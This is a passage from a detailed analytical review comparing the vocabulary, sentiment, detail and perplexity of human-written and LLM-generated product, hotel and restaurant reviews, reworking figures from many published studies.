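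The reversed difference is not strong evidence of a harder vocabulary either. If the program counted each distinct word once, longer reviews would have a lower rate simply because they repeat more words. This would explain the whole difference if doubling a review's length added only about 70 percent more distinct difficult words. The actual increase is probably larger, since difficult words repeat less often than words like "the", but some repetition is likely. Also, people may well have written nearly half of the flagged reviews.

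The 2024 result holds up much better. GPT-4-Turbo's reviews were about 20 percent longer by reading time, which would account for only 4 of the 19 extra difficult words. If the program did not count repeated words, it left out more from the longer reviews, and the true gap is larger.

The 2024 paper also gives lengths in tokens, which Gambetti and Han counted to estimate the cost of the collection. The elite reviews used as prompts averaged 188 tokens, and GPT-4-Turbo's reviews averaged 157. The elite reviews used for comparison should be about as long as the prompts, because Gambetti and Han split the two sets at random. It is hard to see how the machine-written reviews could have more characters but fewer tokens, so one of the figures may be wrong. The machine-written reviews use difficult words more often by either measure, and the gap is wider by tokens, at about 25 difficult words per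 100 tokens against 11 in the elite reviews.

The ARI scores in the same paper imply averages of about 4.5 characters per word for the authentic reviews and 5.1 for GPT-4-Turbo's. Based on those averages, about one word in eight was difficult in the authentic reviews and one in four in GPT-4-Turbo's. The Dale-Chall formula then gives scores of roughly 6.4 and 8.5, which correspond to grades 7–8 and 11–12. Schäfer and colleagues summarize an earlier study of short restaurant reviews in which Mitrović, Andreoletti and Ayoub also found that ChatGPT used more uncommon words than people did.

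### Longer words after editing

When an LLM edits a customer's draft review, it may also make the vocabulary harder. Ziv and colleagues report average word and character counts for each version of their hotel reviews. Dividing characters by words gives the average word length, including the space after each word. This was 5.44 characters for the guests' own reviews, 6.01 after GPT-4o-mini edited them, and 6.12 when the model wrote from ratings and hotel data alone. Most of the increase therefore occurred even when the model had the guest's draft. The increase from editing would add about 2.7 grades on ARI. The requested tone made little difference, with averages between 5.97 and 6.19 for the encouraging, constructive and critical versions.

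Shan, Lee and Hao (2026), in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, studied editing on a larger scale, though not with reviews. They had three LLMs edit 1,000 human texts from Wikipedia, WikiHow, arXiv and Reddit, using 31 prompts for tasks such as fixing the grammar or improving the flow. Every type of edit increased the share of words longer than six letters. Correcting grammar had the smallest effect and, oddly, editing for clarity had the largest. The increase was much larger for Reddit answers and stories than for Wikipedia articles, where it was close to zero. Reviews are informal too, so the larger increases are probably closer to what editing would do to them.

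The sizes of these effects are less certain than their order, because the paper's main text and appendix give different figures for some of the same comparisons. For the share of content words, even the direction of the effect differs between the two.

### Three ways to measure variety

The simplest measure of variety is the type-token ratio, the number of distinct words in a text divided by its total number of words. (A "token" here is one occurrence of a word, not an LLM token.) A text that never repeats a word has a ratio of 1. The ratio falls as a text grows, because its author has to reuse "the", "was" and the name of the product.

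The root type-token ratio, *V* ÷ √*N*, is meant to correct for this. Some software also reports a "corrected" ratio, *V* ÷ √(2*N*), which is the root ratio divided by 1.41 and so contains the same information. To calculate the moving-average ratio, a program finds the plain ratio for words 1 to 50, then words 2 to 51, and so on to the end of the text, and averages the results. Every window is 50 words long, so the length of the text has little effect.

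The kettle review from earlier has 24 words, and only "the" appears twice. Suppose the customer adds another 24 words:

> The shop sent a new kettle after two more weeks. It boils fast too, but the lid is loose and the handle gets hot.

The table shows how each measure changes and includes the complaint about bland soup and GPT-3's version of it. The moving average uses windows of ten words because the texts are short.

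| Text | Words | Distinct words | Plain ratio | Root ratio | Moving average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kettle review | 24 | 23 | 0.96 | 4.69 | 0.99 |
| Kettle review, extended | 48 | 35 | 0.73 | 5.05 | 0.99 |
| Soup complaint, customer | 23 | 20 | 0.87 | 4.17 | 0.98 |
| Soup complaint, GPT-3 | 33 | 26 | 0.79 | 4.53 | 0.96 |

The customer's style is the same in both reviews, but the vocabulary of the extended review seems much poorer by the plain ratio and richer by the root ratio. When a text doubles in length, its number of distinct words has to double to keep the plain ratio constant, but only has to grow by 41 percent to keep the root ratio constant. The number of distinct words in the kettle review grew by 52 percent, so the plain ratio fell and the root ratio rose. Most reviews probably behave the same way, because new words keep appearing quickly in the first few hundred words of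 a text. The root ratio therefore overcorrects for length and tends to favor the longer of two reviews.

The soup complaint shows this effect in a comparison between a person and a machine. GPT-3's version is ten words longer, and the customer's scores higher on the plain ratio but lower on the root ratio. The customer's version also scores slightly higher on the moving average, though a single pair of short texts is weak evidence about GPT-3 in general.

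The moving average is the safest of the three measures for comparing texts of different lengths. Xia and colleagues chose it for this reason, and also told their LLMs how many characters to write so that each text would match a human one in length. In one set of tests, the moving average was among the three features most closely tied to how well a detector trained on one LLM's text worked on another's. This suggests that the gap in vocabulary variety between human and LLM text depends on the LLM. But a 50-word window is too long for the typical Amazon or Trustpilot review, which has only about 30 words.

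### Two studies with opposite results

Ziv and colleagues (2026) conclude that human reviews are more varied than LLM-generated ones, while Schäfer and colleagues (2026) conclude the reverse. Both papers have large samples, but they use different measures.

Ziv and colleagues calculated the plain ratio after removing stopwords, which are very common words such as "the" and "was". Removing these words is why the ratios are so high for reviews of around 200 words. The guests' own reviews averaged 0.872, the edited versions 0.864 and the fully generated ones 0.842. The differences are statistically significant but modest. Cohen's d, which divides the gap between two averages by the typical standard deviation, is about 0.14 for the edited reviews and 0.5 for the fully generated ones.

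Schäfer and colleagues used a software library to calculate 200 features and ranked them by Cohen's d. The four largest differences were in type-token measures, and the machine-written reviews scored higher on all four, with a d of 1.68. These are effectively one result, because two are the root type-token ratio and the other two are that ratio divided by 1.41. The plain type-token ratio is not among the ten features with the largest differences. The machine-written reviews also had about 42 more distinct words each, which would be expected if they were longer.

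The paper doesn't give the average length of the human reviews, only that all of them had between 100 and 300 words. But the published differences allow an estimate. Suppose the plain ratio, *r*, was the same for both groups, and call the average lengths *M* for the machine-written reviews and *H* for the human ones. Then, approximately,

*r*(*M* − *H*) = 41.75 (the gap in distinct words)

*r*(√*M* − √*H*) = 1.57 (the gap in the root ratio)

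Dividing the first equation by the second gives √*M* + √*H* = 26.6. The machine-written reviews averaged 194 words in one of the three subsets and 234 in another, so 210 is a reasonable guess for *M*. The human reviews would then average about 147 words, and *r* would be 0.66. Both are realistic. Short reviews are much more common than long ones, so a sample limited to 100 to 300 words should contain many near the lower limit. A ratio of about two-thirds is normal for English texts of this length.

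The estimate doesn't depend much on the assumption that the ratios were equal. Whenever the machine-written reviews average between 194 and 234 words and the plain ratio is between 0.60 and 0.75, the two groups' plain ratios stay within about 0.02 of each other. The very large difference in the root ratio is therefore compatible with almost no difference in the plain ratio.

The guests' original reviews in the hotel data averaged 188 words, the edited versions 265 and the fully generated ones 201. If stopwords made up the same share of each version, the edited reviews would score about 18 percent higher than the originals on the root ratio, and the fully generated ones would score about the same.

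| Machine-written reviews compared with human ones | Plain ratio | Root ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Ziv and colleagues, edited | Slightly lower (0.864 against 0.872) | About 18 percent higher (estimated) |
| Ziv and colleagues, fully generated | Lower (0.842 against 0.872) | About equal (estimated) |
| Schäfer and colleagues | About equal (estimated) | Higher by 1.57 |

Most of the conflict therefore comes from length and the choice of measure. On either measure, the two studies' results are much closer than their conclusions suggest.

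Neither measure compares variety correctly when reviews differ in length, however. It is better to estimate how varied the human reviews would have been if they were as long as the machine-written ones. In the data of Schäfer and colleagues, the human reviews would need about 63 more words to match that length. If half of those words were new to the review, the gap in distinct words would shrink from 42 to about 10. Length would then explain about three-quarters of that gap and a little over half of the gap in the root ratio, and the machine-written reviews would still be somewhat more varied.

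The edited hotel reviews also look more varied than the originals on this basis, because they were 77 words longer but their plain ratio hardly fell. It was 0.864, and would have dropped to about 0.84 if a quarter of the added content words had been repeats.

The fully generated hotel reviews are the only case where people may use a more varied vocabulary than the model. These reviews were on average only 13 words longer than the guests' reviews, which on the same assumption explains less than 0.01 of the 0.03 difference in the ratio. The rest could be a real difference, since the model had only ratings and basic hotel data to write about, or it could come from variation in the length of the guests' reviews. The plain ratio falls fastest at the beginning of a text, so a mixture of very short and very long reviews has a higher average ratio than a set of medium-length reviews. Such a mixture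 would also make the ratios more spread out, and the guests' ratios had a standard deviation of 0.075, compared with 0.033 for the model's. Ziv and colleagues report only the average lengths, so the size of this effect is unknown.

The rest of the difference between the studies may come from the varied tones, misspellings and word swaps that Schäfer and colleagues built into their collection. A program counts each new misspelling as a new word, which raises the measured variety. The software-altered reviews did score highest on the type-token measures, although they were also the longest.

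### Variety at matched lengths in other genres

Shan and colleagues tested whether length explains the difference in variety, using about 5,000 human texts and 40,000 texts generated by eight LLMs. The average plain ratio of the LLM texts was two standard deviations above the human average. The researchers then sorted the texts into four groups by length and trained a separate classifier on each. The plain ratio was the most useful of 14 features in every group, so length can't account for the whole result. This supports the view that an LLM's text repeats fewer words than a person's text of the same length, at least in encyclopedia articles, how-to guides, abstracts, Reddit answers and stories.

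The ratio's usefulness varied by model. For OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 120B, it did not measurably contribute to the classifier's accuracy. In a smaller test with newer commercial models, it was the most useful feature for Gemini 3 Flash but only the fourth most useful for GPT-5.4 mini. For Llama 3.1 8B, the only model tested at different temperatures, it remained the most useful feature when the temperature was lowered to 0.3 or raised to 1.0.

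Editing raised the ratio much less (Cohen's d = 0.24), and even this increase seems to be largely due to the texts getting shorter. Requests for conciseness shortened the texts most and raised the ratio most, followed on both counts by edits for clarity, paraphrasing and fluency. When the LLMs added detail, the texts grew longer and the ratio barely changed.

Grammar correction was the only type of edit that lowered the ratio, although it barely changed the length. One likely reason is that correcting a misspelled word often turns it into a word already in the text. Another is that Shan and colleagues counted punctuation marks as words, so every comma an LLM added was a repeat.

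### A smaller vocabulary across many reviews

Each review in a set can use varied words even when the set as a whole draws on a small vocabulary. Type-token ratios for single reviews don't measure this, because a model that used the same 100 different words in every review would get an excellent score each time.

In the hotel data, this is where people and machines differ most. Ziv and colleagues counted the distinct words in each complete set of 56,593 reviews:

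| Version | Total words (millions) | Distinct words |
|---|---|---|
| Guests' own reviews | 10.6 | 193,493 |
| Edited by GPT-4o-mini | 15.0 | 103,269 |
| Fully generated, neutral | 11.4 | 18,299 |

Each total is the average review length multiplied by the number of reviews. Length can't explain the result, because both machine-written sets contain more text than the original and should, other things being equal, contain more distinct words.

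The tenfold gap in distinct words exaggerates the difference between the guests' vocabulary and the model's, because the guests' count of 193,493 must include many misspellings, names, numbers and words run together by a missing space, such as "room.The". The edited version gives a rough idea of how many. Nearly half of the distinct words disappeared when GPT-4o-mini edited the reviews, even though it had the full draft and could keep the names of restaurants, streets and staff. Many of the lost words were probably errors, though some must have been unusual words that the model replaced with common ones.

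The next drop, from 103,269 to 18,299, has a different cause. Without a draft, the model had no information about which waiter was helpful or which café was around the corner, so its reviews lacked those names and other details that only a guest could have known. The figures don't show how much of the drop comes from the missing names and how much from repeated use of the same few adjectives.

The prompt also had some effect on vocabulary size. Reviews generated with the critical prompt contained 28,741 distinct words, 57 percent more than those generated with the neutral prompt. They were also about a third longer, but the constructive prompt produced reviews nearly as long with only 20,909 distinct words. Asking for complaints apparently led GPT-4o-mini to use a wider range of words, though still less than a third as many as in the edited reviews.

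## Word choice: feeling, personal reference and detail

Counting distinct words doesn't show whether people and LLMs prefer different kinds of words, because "wonderful" and "Tuesday" count equally. Researchers therefore have to sort the words by kind, and there are three common ways to do it.

The oldest methods use dictionaries. Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), a program that psychologists use widely, checks each word against lists for categories such as positive emotion, first-person pronouns and time, and reports the percentage of words in each category. It also combines categories into scores such as "analytical thinking" and "authenticity", but these names overstate what the scores measure. Articles and prepositions raise the analytical score and pronouns lower it, regardless of the quality of the reasoning. The main weakness of dictionaries is that they ignore context. The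 earlier kettle review is a complaint, but a dictionary that lists "nice" and not "cracked" would score it as 4 percent positive and 0 percent negative.

Part-of-speech taggers label each word as a noun, verb, adjective and so on, using the words around it. They are trained on hand-labeled text, most of it edited prose, and they make more mistakes on casual writing. In "works great", for example, "great" looks like an adjective but functions as an adverb, and two taggers may label it differently.

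A sentiment classifier is a language model trained on texts that people have marked as positive or negative. It can classify "the lid cracked after two weeks" as negative, but it gives the whole review a single score, usually close to one end of its scale. A review from a diner who loved the food and hated the wait is therefore scored as simply positive or negative.

### Positive tone and star ratings

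Gambetti and Han measured sentiment with SiEBERT, a classifier that scores text from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive). In the 2023 Yelp data, the reviews they flagged as GPT-3 text averaged 0.71 and the rest averaged 0.47. If nearly all scores are close to −1 or 1, about 86 percent of the flagged reviews were positive, compared with 74 percent of the others. But the flagged reviews also had higher star ratings (4.37 against 3.94), so the difference in sentiment may partly reflect more satisfied customers.

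The 2023 study did not adjust tone for star rating, but its test statistics allow a rough check. The gap in stars is 0.30 standard deviations and the gap in tone is 0.28. If stars and tone have a correlation of 0.8, which is plausible for Yelp, the difference in stars alone would produce a gap of about 0.21 on the study's tone scale, nearly all of the observed 0.24. At the strictest cutoff, which leaves only about 130 flagged reviews, both gaps grow to about 0.46 standard deviations. The result is therefore poor evidence that GPT-3 words the same opinion more warmly than a person would.

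Shan and Jia (2024), in *Generative AI or Real Users?*, worked with reviews of known authorship. They took 11,169 Yelp reviews of 104 food stores, restaurants and shops belonging to popular brands, and had ChatGPT 3.5 write the same number. The prompt contained only the store's name and address. ChatGPT's reviews were more positive, by 0.10 on a scale where customers averaged 0.22, but ChatGPT also chose its own star ratings, and these were 0.56 higher. (In roughly a third of cases it gave no rating.)

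Both gaps were smaller at stores with higher overall ratings. In the model that Shan and Jia fitted, ChatGPT's ratings were about 1.3 stars above the customers' at a three-star store and about equal to them at a 4.5-star store. The gap in tone shrank from 0.12 at a three-star store to 0.02 at a five-star one. Shan and Jia suggest that ChatGPT learned from mostly positive text about well-rated stores. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT had no information about how good each store was and praised them all.

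Ziv and colleagues removed this problem by giving GPT-4o-mini the guest's own ratings. They measured tone with VADER, a sentiment dictionary that gives each text a positive, a negative and a neutral score. Their test statistics cover 1,000 pairs of reviews, and dividing each by the square root of 1,000 shows how large the average change was compared with its variation from pair to pair:

| Score | Edited by GPT-4o-mini | Fully generated |
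|---|---|---|
| Positive | Up 0.48 | Up 0.69 |
| Negative | Down 0.38 | Down 0.87 |
| Neutral | Down 0.29 | Down 0.33 |

So LLM-generated reviews can have a more positive tone than human reviews with the same star rating. For the fully generated reviews, the largest change is the drop in negative words. A guest who gives five stars may still complain about the elevator, but a model given only the rating has no information about such problems.

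The result for the edited reviews has another possible cause. GPT-4o-mini had instructions to make the draft fit the star rating, and 72 percent of the ratings were four or five stars. Pushing every review toward its rating would make such a collection more positive on average, even if the bad reviews became harsher. GPT-3 made the soup complaint in Gambetti and Han's paper harsher. It kept the customer's doubt about whether the bland soup was a one-off, but added that they "didn't enjoy it at all" and wouldn't recommend the place. If LLMs tend to exaggerate whatever opinion they receive, they will appear biased toward praise because most reviews are favorable.

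*Man or Machine* (Sagi and Jabotinsky, 2025) compared movie reviews by people with machine-written equivalents and found similar use of emotion words. The machine-written reviews expressed more confidence and had more "positive connectives". In studies of text coherence, these are words that extend a point, such as "and" and "also", as opposed to "but" and "however".

### The range of emotions

A positive review can express different emotions, such as gratitude, amusement or relief. Ziv and colleagues ran a classifier with 28 emotion categories on 1,000 reviews of each type and recorded the strongest emotion in each review. The guests' own reviews covered 22 categories, the edited versions 14 and the fully generated ones only 9. Admiration was by far the most common emotion in the machine-written reviews.

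The counts somewhat overstate the contrast, because a category that appears once in 1,000 reviews counts as much as one that appears 500 times. The difference between 22 and 14 could therefore come from a few unusual guests. Ziv and colleagues repeated their other tests on larger samples, but the classifier was too slow for those. The finding that admiration dominates is more reliable because it involves a large share of the reviews.

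The edited and fully generated reviews were also more alike in content than the guests' reviews. Ziv and colleagues converted each review into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and compared every pair within a set. On a scale where identical texts score 1, the average similarity was 0.47 for the guests' reviews, 0.51 for the edited versions and 0.57 for the fully generated ones.

### Truthful, deceptive and machine-written hotel reviews

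Most comparisons include only customers' reviews and a model's, so they can't separate the effect of being a machine from the effect of never having stayed at the hotel. Markowitz, Hancock and Bailenson compared hotel reviews by ChatGPT with both truthful reviews by guests and fake ones by people who had never stayed there. All the human reviews came from the dataset by Ott and colleagues.

*Can human intelligence safeguard against artificial intelligence?* (Chein, Martinez and Barone, 2024) reports that ChatGPT's reviews scored higher on LIWC's analytical measure and had a more positive emotional tone. *I Slept Like a Baby* (Giorgi, Markowitz and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up that shares an author with the original study, gives a fuller account. It reports that ChatGPT's reviews used more adjectives and were harder to read. Elsewhere it describes them as more emotional but less descriptive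 than fake reviews written by people. Deception researchers often measure description by counting adjectives, so "less" is probably a mistake for "more".

The positive tone seems to extend beyond hotel reviews, but the analytical style may not. Chein and colleagues compared human and AI texts in the style of social media and blog posts. The AI texts were again more positive, but their analytical scores did not differ from those of the human texts.

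For the follow-up, Giorgi and colleagues used 400 truthful reviews, 400 fake reviews written by people and 400 new reviews by ChatGPT 3.5, all positive and about the same 20 Chicago hotels. They scored each review on 13 traits, including age, empathy and the Big Five personality traits. Software estimated these traits from the wording, using links found between people's social media posts and their questionnaire answers. These links are often weak (the correlation for empathy is 0.26), so a high empathy score means only that a review used words typical of Facebook users who describe themselves as empathetic.

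The truthful and deceptive human reviews differed significantly on only one trait, empathy. ChatGPT's reviews scored higher than both human groups on openness, emotional stability and empathy, and varied less on most traits. On 11 of the 13 traits, ChatGPT's reviews were closer to the deceptive human reviews than to the truthful ones, but the two human groups were closer to each other than either was to ChatGPT.

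This suggests that the measured differences depend more on whether a person or an LLM chose the words than on whether the writer stayed at the hotel. The two groups of human reviews also had a reason to differ apart from honesty, since one came from TripAdvisor and the other from paid crowd workers. *Confounds and overestimations in fake review detection*, which covers smartphone reviews written by people, reports that paid participants wrote in a more factual style than Amazon customers. Such a difference should have made the two groups of hotel reviews less alike, but they were still nearly the same.

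Giorgi and colleagues used strong repetition penalties to get diverse and creative reviews from ChatGPT. The penalties cut the odds of ChatGPT choosing a token about twentyfold after one use and about 150-fold after two uses. ChatGPT's reviews still varied less than the human ones, which makes the difference in variety more convincing. However, the penalties also discourage words that people repeat constantly, such as "I" and "was", so this collection is a poor guide to how often ChatGPT normally uses them.

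### Adjectives and objects

*Ensemble learning approach for distinguishing human and computer-generated Arabic reviews* (Alhayan and Himdi, 2024) summarizes a study by Buscaldi and Liyanage that also found more adjectives in machine-written reviews. They compared 800 truthful hotel reviews, half of them negative, with reviews by GPT-2, GPT-3 and TinyLlama, a very small open model. Judgments such as "unhelpful" and "terrible" were typical of the machine-written reviews, while words for objects, places and people, such as "door", "coffee" and "she", were typical of the guests' reviews. The models also favored a fixed pattern, an aspect of the hotel followed by "was" or "were" and an adjective, while guests more often used phrases like "in the room".

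Shan and Jia's data fit this. They measured subjectivity with a dictionary made up mostly of adjectives, and ChatGPT's reviews scored 0.67 on average, against 0.57 for customers' reviews. This gap is about 0.8 standard deviations, more than twice the gap in positive tone, and it depended much less on the store's rating, falling only from 0.12 at a three-star store to 0.08 at a five-star one. ChatGPT's preference for evaluative words is therefore harder to explain by its generous ratings.

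Mitrović, Andreoletti and Ayoub looked for typical wording by training a classifier on 1,000 human restaurant reviews, a few hundred that ChatGPT wrote from short requests, and 1,000 human reviews that ChatGPT had rephrased. They then used SHAP, which estimates how much each word contributed to the classifier's prediction. According to Alhayan and Himdi's summary, ChatGPT's style was polite and lacked irony and metaphor. Most of the tools above would also misclassify irony, since a dictionary counts the "lovely" in "lovely hair in my soup" as praise.

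Alhayan and Himdi's own study is the main test on reviews outside English, and its results look dramatic:

| Share of words (percent) | Customers | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Adjectives | 0.46 | 6.3 |
| All pronouns | 3.16 | 4.3 |
| Singular pronouns | 2.44 | 4.7 |
| Plural pronouns | 2.9 | 1.07 |
| Hedges, such as "maybe" | 2.5 | 0.05 |
| Intensifiers, such as "very" | 6.8 | 0.01 |
| Places | 1.8 | 0.009 |
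| Months | 1.3 | 0.07 |

These figures can't all be right. For the machine-written reviews, the figure for singular pronouns is higher than the figure for all pronouns. The customers supposedly used only one adjective in every 217 words, although words like "good" and "great" are common in product reviews. The machine-written text came from GPT-2 and another early model, ULMFiT. Models trained to imitate reviews are unlikely to have used intensifiers 680 times less often than the reviewers did.

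The study's texts are about 40,000 English Amazon reviews, half of them machine-written, that other researchers translated into Arabic with Google Translate. The English originals appear to be the collection by Salminen and colleagues. The study therefore shows little about how Arabic-speaking customers or current LLMs write.

Rodrigues, Sturm and Pinheiro (2026), in *A linguistic comparison between human- and AI-generated content*, provide better evidence, though from Portuguese news articles rather than reviews. They compared articles by people with articles by GPT-4o, Mistral Large and Llama 3.3 70B. In factual news, all three models used more than twice as many positive emotion words as the human writers and fewer than half as many informal expressions. Rodrigues and colleagues think the models' lack of anger and sadness probably comes from training that steers them away from upsetting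 text, a form of post-training.

### First-person words and details

The smartphone study found that people who owned the phone described it in more personal terms, such as "I" and "my", than people who didn't, but only in positive reviews. Rodrigues and colleagues found more personal references in human news articles than in AI ones, but a model writing a review has to pose as someone who has used the product, which a news article doesn't require. In Giorgi and colleagues' study, ChatGPT wrote "I slept like a baby every night", which LIWC would count as highly personal.

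Concrete details should be harder to fake because the model needs a source for them. Shan and Jia's ChatGPT reviews, written from a name and an address, averaged 52 words, compared with 98 for the customers' reviews, perhaps because the model had few details to include.

AI-assisted writing can also leave out details that the writer knows. *Writing with AI boosts trust-building efficiency* compares messages that people wrote alone with messages they wrote with AI help. The AI-assisted messages were longer but contained fewer number words, and they scored lower on LIWC's authenticity measure. These were personal messages, not reviews, but customers also use numbers in reviews to give prices, dates and waiting times.

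### A customer's notes after rewriting

The brunch review that Gambetti and Han printed shows how this happens, since GPT-3 had the customer's full text in front of it.

| | Customer | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | "Came here for brunch" | "Overall, I had a good experience" |
| Food | "good" | "delicious" |
| Owner | Randy, who came out to greet the tables | Not mentioned |
| Wait | Long, with several tables complaining | Long |
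| Advice | Serve biscuits or rolls to people waiting | "address the hunger issue" |
| Rating | Four stars, nearly fewer | Says it would have been four stars |

GPT-3 kept the dishes and the main complaint. It left out the people (Randy and the annoyed customers at the other tables) and turned a practical suggestion into a vague phrase. It also got the rating wrong. The customer nearly withheld the fourth star because of the wait, but GPT-3's version implies that the restaurant didn't earn it.

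Counting words would miss most of this. Both versions contain two first-person words, so GPT-3's scores as slightly more personal because it is shorter (49 words against 65). A sentiment classifier would probably label both positive.

The dim sum review lost details of the same kind. The customer paid $8 a dish at a restaurant "near my hood", and GPT-3 reduced this to prices "a little higher than I'm used to paying". It kept one of the customer's two exclamation marks. Giorgi and colleagues cite earlier research that found less such expressive punctuation in ChatGPT's writing in general.

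These three examples come from a 2022 model that was told to treat the customer's text as notes. A newer model told to keep every fact would probably keep the mention of Randy.

### Prompts that ask for feeling or a personal tone

Researchers disagree about how emotional LLMs are by default, and the prompt explains much of the disagreement. Giorgi and colleagues cite work that describes LLMs as neutral unless asked for emotion, and Schäfer and colleagues requested emotional language for that reason. Yet the ChatGPT hotel reviews were more emotional than the human ones. In the follow-up, the prompt asked for a positive review, and a model that answers factual questions neutrally can still write effusively when asked. But the people who wrote the fake hotel reviews were given the same instruction, so it can't explain why ChatGPT was more effusive than they were.

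Ziv and colleagues had fully generated reviews in several tones but measured sentiment and emotion only in the neutral ones, so it is unclear whether a different tone would bring back some of the missing emotions. The critical prompt, which told the model to stress disappointments, would almost certainly have reversed the positive tone.

Grammar may be harder to change than mood. *Do LLMs write like humans?* (2024) reports that post-trained models kept a dense, noun-heavy style even when the prompt asked them to match informal speech or writing.

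The prompt also affects how much detail a review contains. If a user asks for a waiter's name, a price and a check-in time, the model will include all three, and the review won't score low on a count of concrete words. But the model makes up any of these details that the prompt doesn't supply.

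## Perplexity: how predictable the reviews are

Perplexity measures how predictable a review's wording is to a language model, called the scoring model. The scoring model computes how likely each token was, given the text before it. Perplexity is low if the wording was predictable to the model and high if it was not, so it depends on word order, which reading grades and word lists largely ignore. The scoring model is usually not the one that wrote the text.

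For a text of *t* tokens,

Perplexity = exp[ −(1 ÷ *t*) × Σ log *p*(*x*ᵢ | *x*₁ … *x*ᵢ₋₁) ]

where *p* is the probability that the scoring model gave to token *x*ᵢ after all the tokens before it. Multiplying the probabilities together, dividing 1 by the product and taking the *t*-th root gives the same number.

Suppose a text has four tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.8. Their product is 0.01, so the perplexity is the fourth root of 100, or 3.16. The text was about as predictable to the scoring model, on average, as if each token had been drawn from three equally likely options. If the third probability falls to 0.01, the perplexity rises to 5.62.

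One unlikely token therefore raised the score by 78 percent. As *Text vectorization via transformer-based language models and n-gram perplexities* (2023) points out, that token may be a simple typing error, and very different texts can have the same score. For example, four tokens with a probability of 0.316 each would also give 3.16. A single token matters less in a longer text. The same tenfold drop in one probability raises the perplexity of a 40-token review by about 6 percent and that of a 200-token review by about 1 percent.

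### What the score depends on

The same text can have very different perplexities under different scoring models. *RAID* (2024), a large collection of human and machine-written texts in genres such as news, recipes and reviews, gives average scores from two of them:

| Source of the text | Scored by LLaMA 7B | Scored by GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|
| People | 9.09 | 21.2 |
| GPT-4 | 5.01 | 13.4 |
| ChatGPT | 3.39 | 9.31 |
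| GPT-3 | 3.90 | 8.12 |
| GPT-2 | 8.33 | 8.10 |

GPT-2's text was almost as hard to predict as human text when scored by LLaMA 7B, but the easiest of all when scored by GPT-2 XL. *WaveDetect* (2026), in its list of RAID's contents, names GPT-2 XL as the model that wrote this text, which explains why that model found it so predictable. Predictability therefore depends on the scoring model. Scores from different models also aren't comparable, partly because perplexity is an average per token and each model splits text into tokens in its own way.

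Many researchers still measure perplexity with small, old models. *Detecting the Machine* (2026) describes a test with five models from the GPT-2 and GPT-Neo families, each with at most 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). It states that such models give LLM text systematically lower perplexity than human text.

A text's length also affects its perplexity. In *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022) used GPT-2 Large to score 2,786 passages from good Wikipedia articles. Most passages shorter than 25 tokens scored between 100 and 1,000. Longer passages scored lower, and the scores became fairly stable above about 100 tokens. The average Amazon review has 30 words, well below that length.

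One of their examples shows why. A sentence about rulings that pleased the lower class scored 77.3 on its own. The next sentence in the article, about the emperor Nero's obsession with popularity, scored 187.9 on its own. Together they scored 60.6. Based on these figures, the second sentence must have scored only about 40 when it followed the first, which had already mentioned Nero and his wish to please. The opening words of any text have no earlier context to make them more predictable, and they make up a larger share of a short review.

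Wang and colleagues also found that small changes to the text had large effects. Removing the final punctuation mark raised the average perplexity from 169 to 280, which matters for reviews because some customers leave out periods. Repeating the last ten tokens of each passage lowered the average from 412 to 36 even though it made the passages worse, which shows that low perplexity doesn't guarantee good writing. These averages include some extremely high scores, so they overstate the effect on a typical passage.

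Researchers must also decide whether to give the scoring model the prompt along with the review. GPT-3's version of the complaint about bland soup begins by naming the restaurant, Noona Noodles, which the customer's own review did not. Given only the review, a scoring model will assign that name a very low probability. The prompt contained the name and the customer's complaint, so including it makes the name and much of the rest easy to predict. Researchers don't have the prompt for a review on a live site, so Gambetti and Han scored reviews alone, and RAID removed the prompts from its texts.

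Including the preceding text's tokens in the average causes a different problem. In *What Makes Pre-trained Language Models Better Zero-shot Learners?* (2022), a short chat message had a perplexity of 17.21, which fell to 5.85 when a long string of nonsense words came before it. The lower figure averages over the nonsense as well as the message, so it doesn't measure how predictable the message was.

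### GPT-4-Turbo and the elite reviewers

The clearest result for reviews comes from Gambetti and Han's 2024 collection, scored with GPT-Neo 125M, a small open model built to the same design as GPT-3. GPT-4-Turbo's reviews had an average perplexity of 38.19, compared with 55.56 for the authentic ones. This means GPT-Neo gave a typical token a probability of about 2.6 percent in the machine-written reviews and 1.8 percent in the authentic ones. Mitrović, Andreoletti and Ayoub also found that ChatGPT's short restaurant reviews had lower perplexity than people's.

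The authentic reviews also varied far more, with a standard deviation of 41.43, compared with 11.31 for GPT-4-Turbo's. Perplexity can't fall below 1 but has no upper limit, so a standard deviation this close to the average means that some authentic reviews had very high scores, which raise the average. If the scores follow a log-normal curve, which has a long tail of high values, the medians would be about 45 for the authentic reviews and 37 for GPT-4-Turbo's. The gap between the medians would then be 8 points, compared with 17 between the averages, and a random authentic review would score higher than a random GPT-4-Turbo review only about 60 percent of the time.

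Review length probably explains little of the gap in average perplexity, because the two groups had fairly similar average lengths, and reviews of that length are long enough for stable scores. Length may explain more of the difference in spread, since more of the authentic reviews would have been short enough to get a very high score.

The prompt may have narrowed the gap in perplexity, because phrases that GPT-4-Turbo copied from a customer's review would have been as hard for GPT-Neo to predict as they were in the original.

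### The flagged Yelp reviews

A year earlier, Gambetti and Han had found the opposite. In their 2023 data, the live Yelp reviews that their classifier flagged as GPT-3 text had a higher average perplexity (83.38) than the rest (78.70) at their main cutoff, an estimated probability of 0.5708. The flagged reviews' average fell as the cutoff rose, and above 0.7 it was lower than that of the other reviews.

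As with the reading grades, the difference at the main cutoff is only about 4 percent of a standard deviation, and a few reviews could produce it. If 11 of the roughly 11,000 flagged reviews had scores near 5,000, they would raise the group's average by almost 5 points. Very short texts can have scores that high.

Gambetti and Han attribute the result to misclassification. They argue that a higher cutoff leaves fewer human reviews in the flagged group, so the group's average moves toward the true, lower perplexity of machine-written text. The flagged group probably did contain many human reviews, nearly half by the estimate given earlier. But mixing ordinary human reviews with more predictable ones would only narrow the gap, not raise the group's average above the human average, so the human reviews flagged by mistake must have been unusually unpredictable.

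If GPT-3's reviews scored 31 percent below the unflagged ones, the same proportion as GPT-4-Turbo's in 2024, they would average about 54. The human reviews in the flagged group would then need an unusually high average of about 116 for the whole group to average 83.38.

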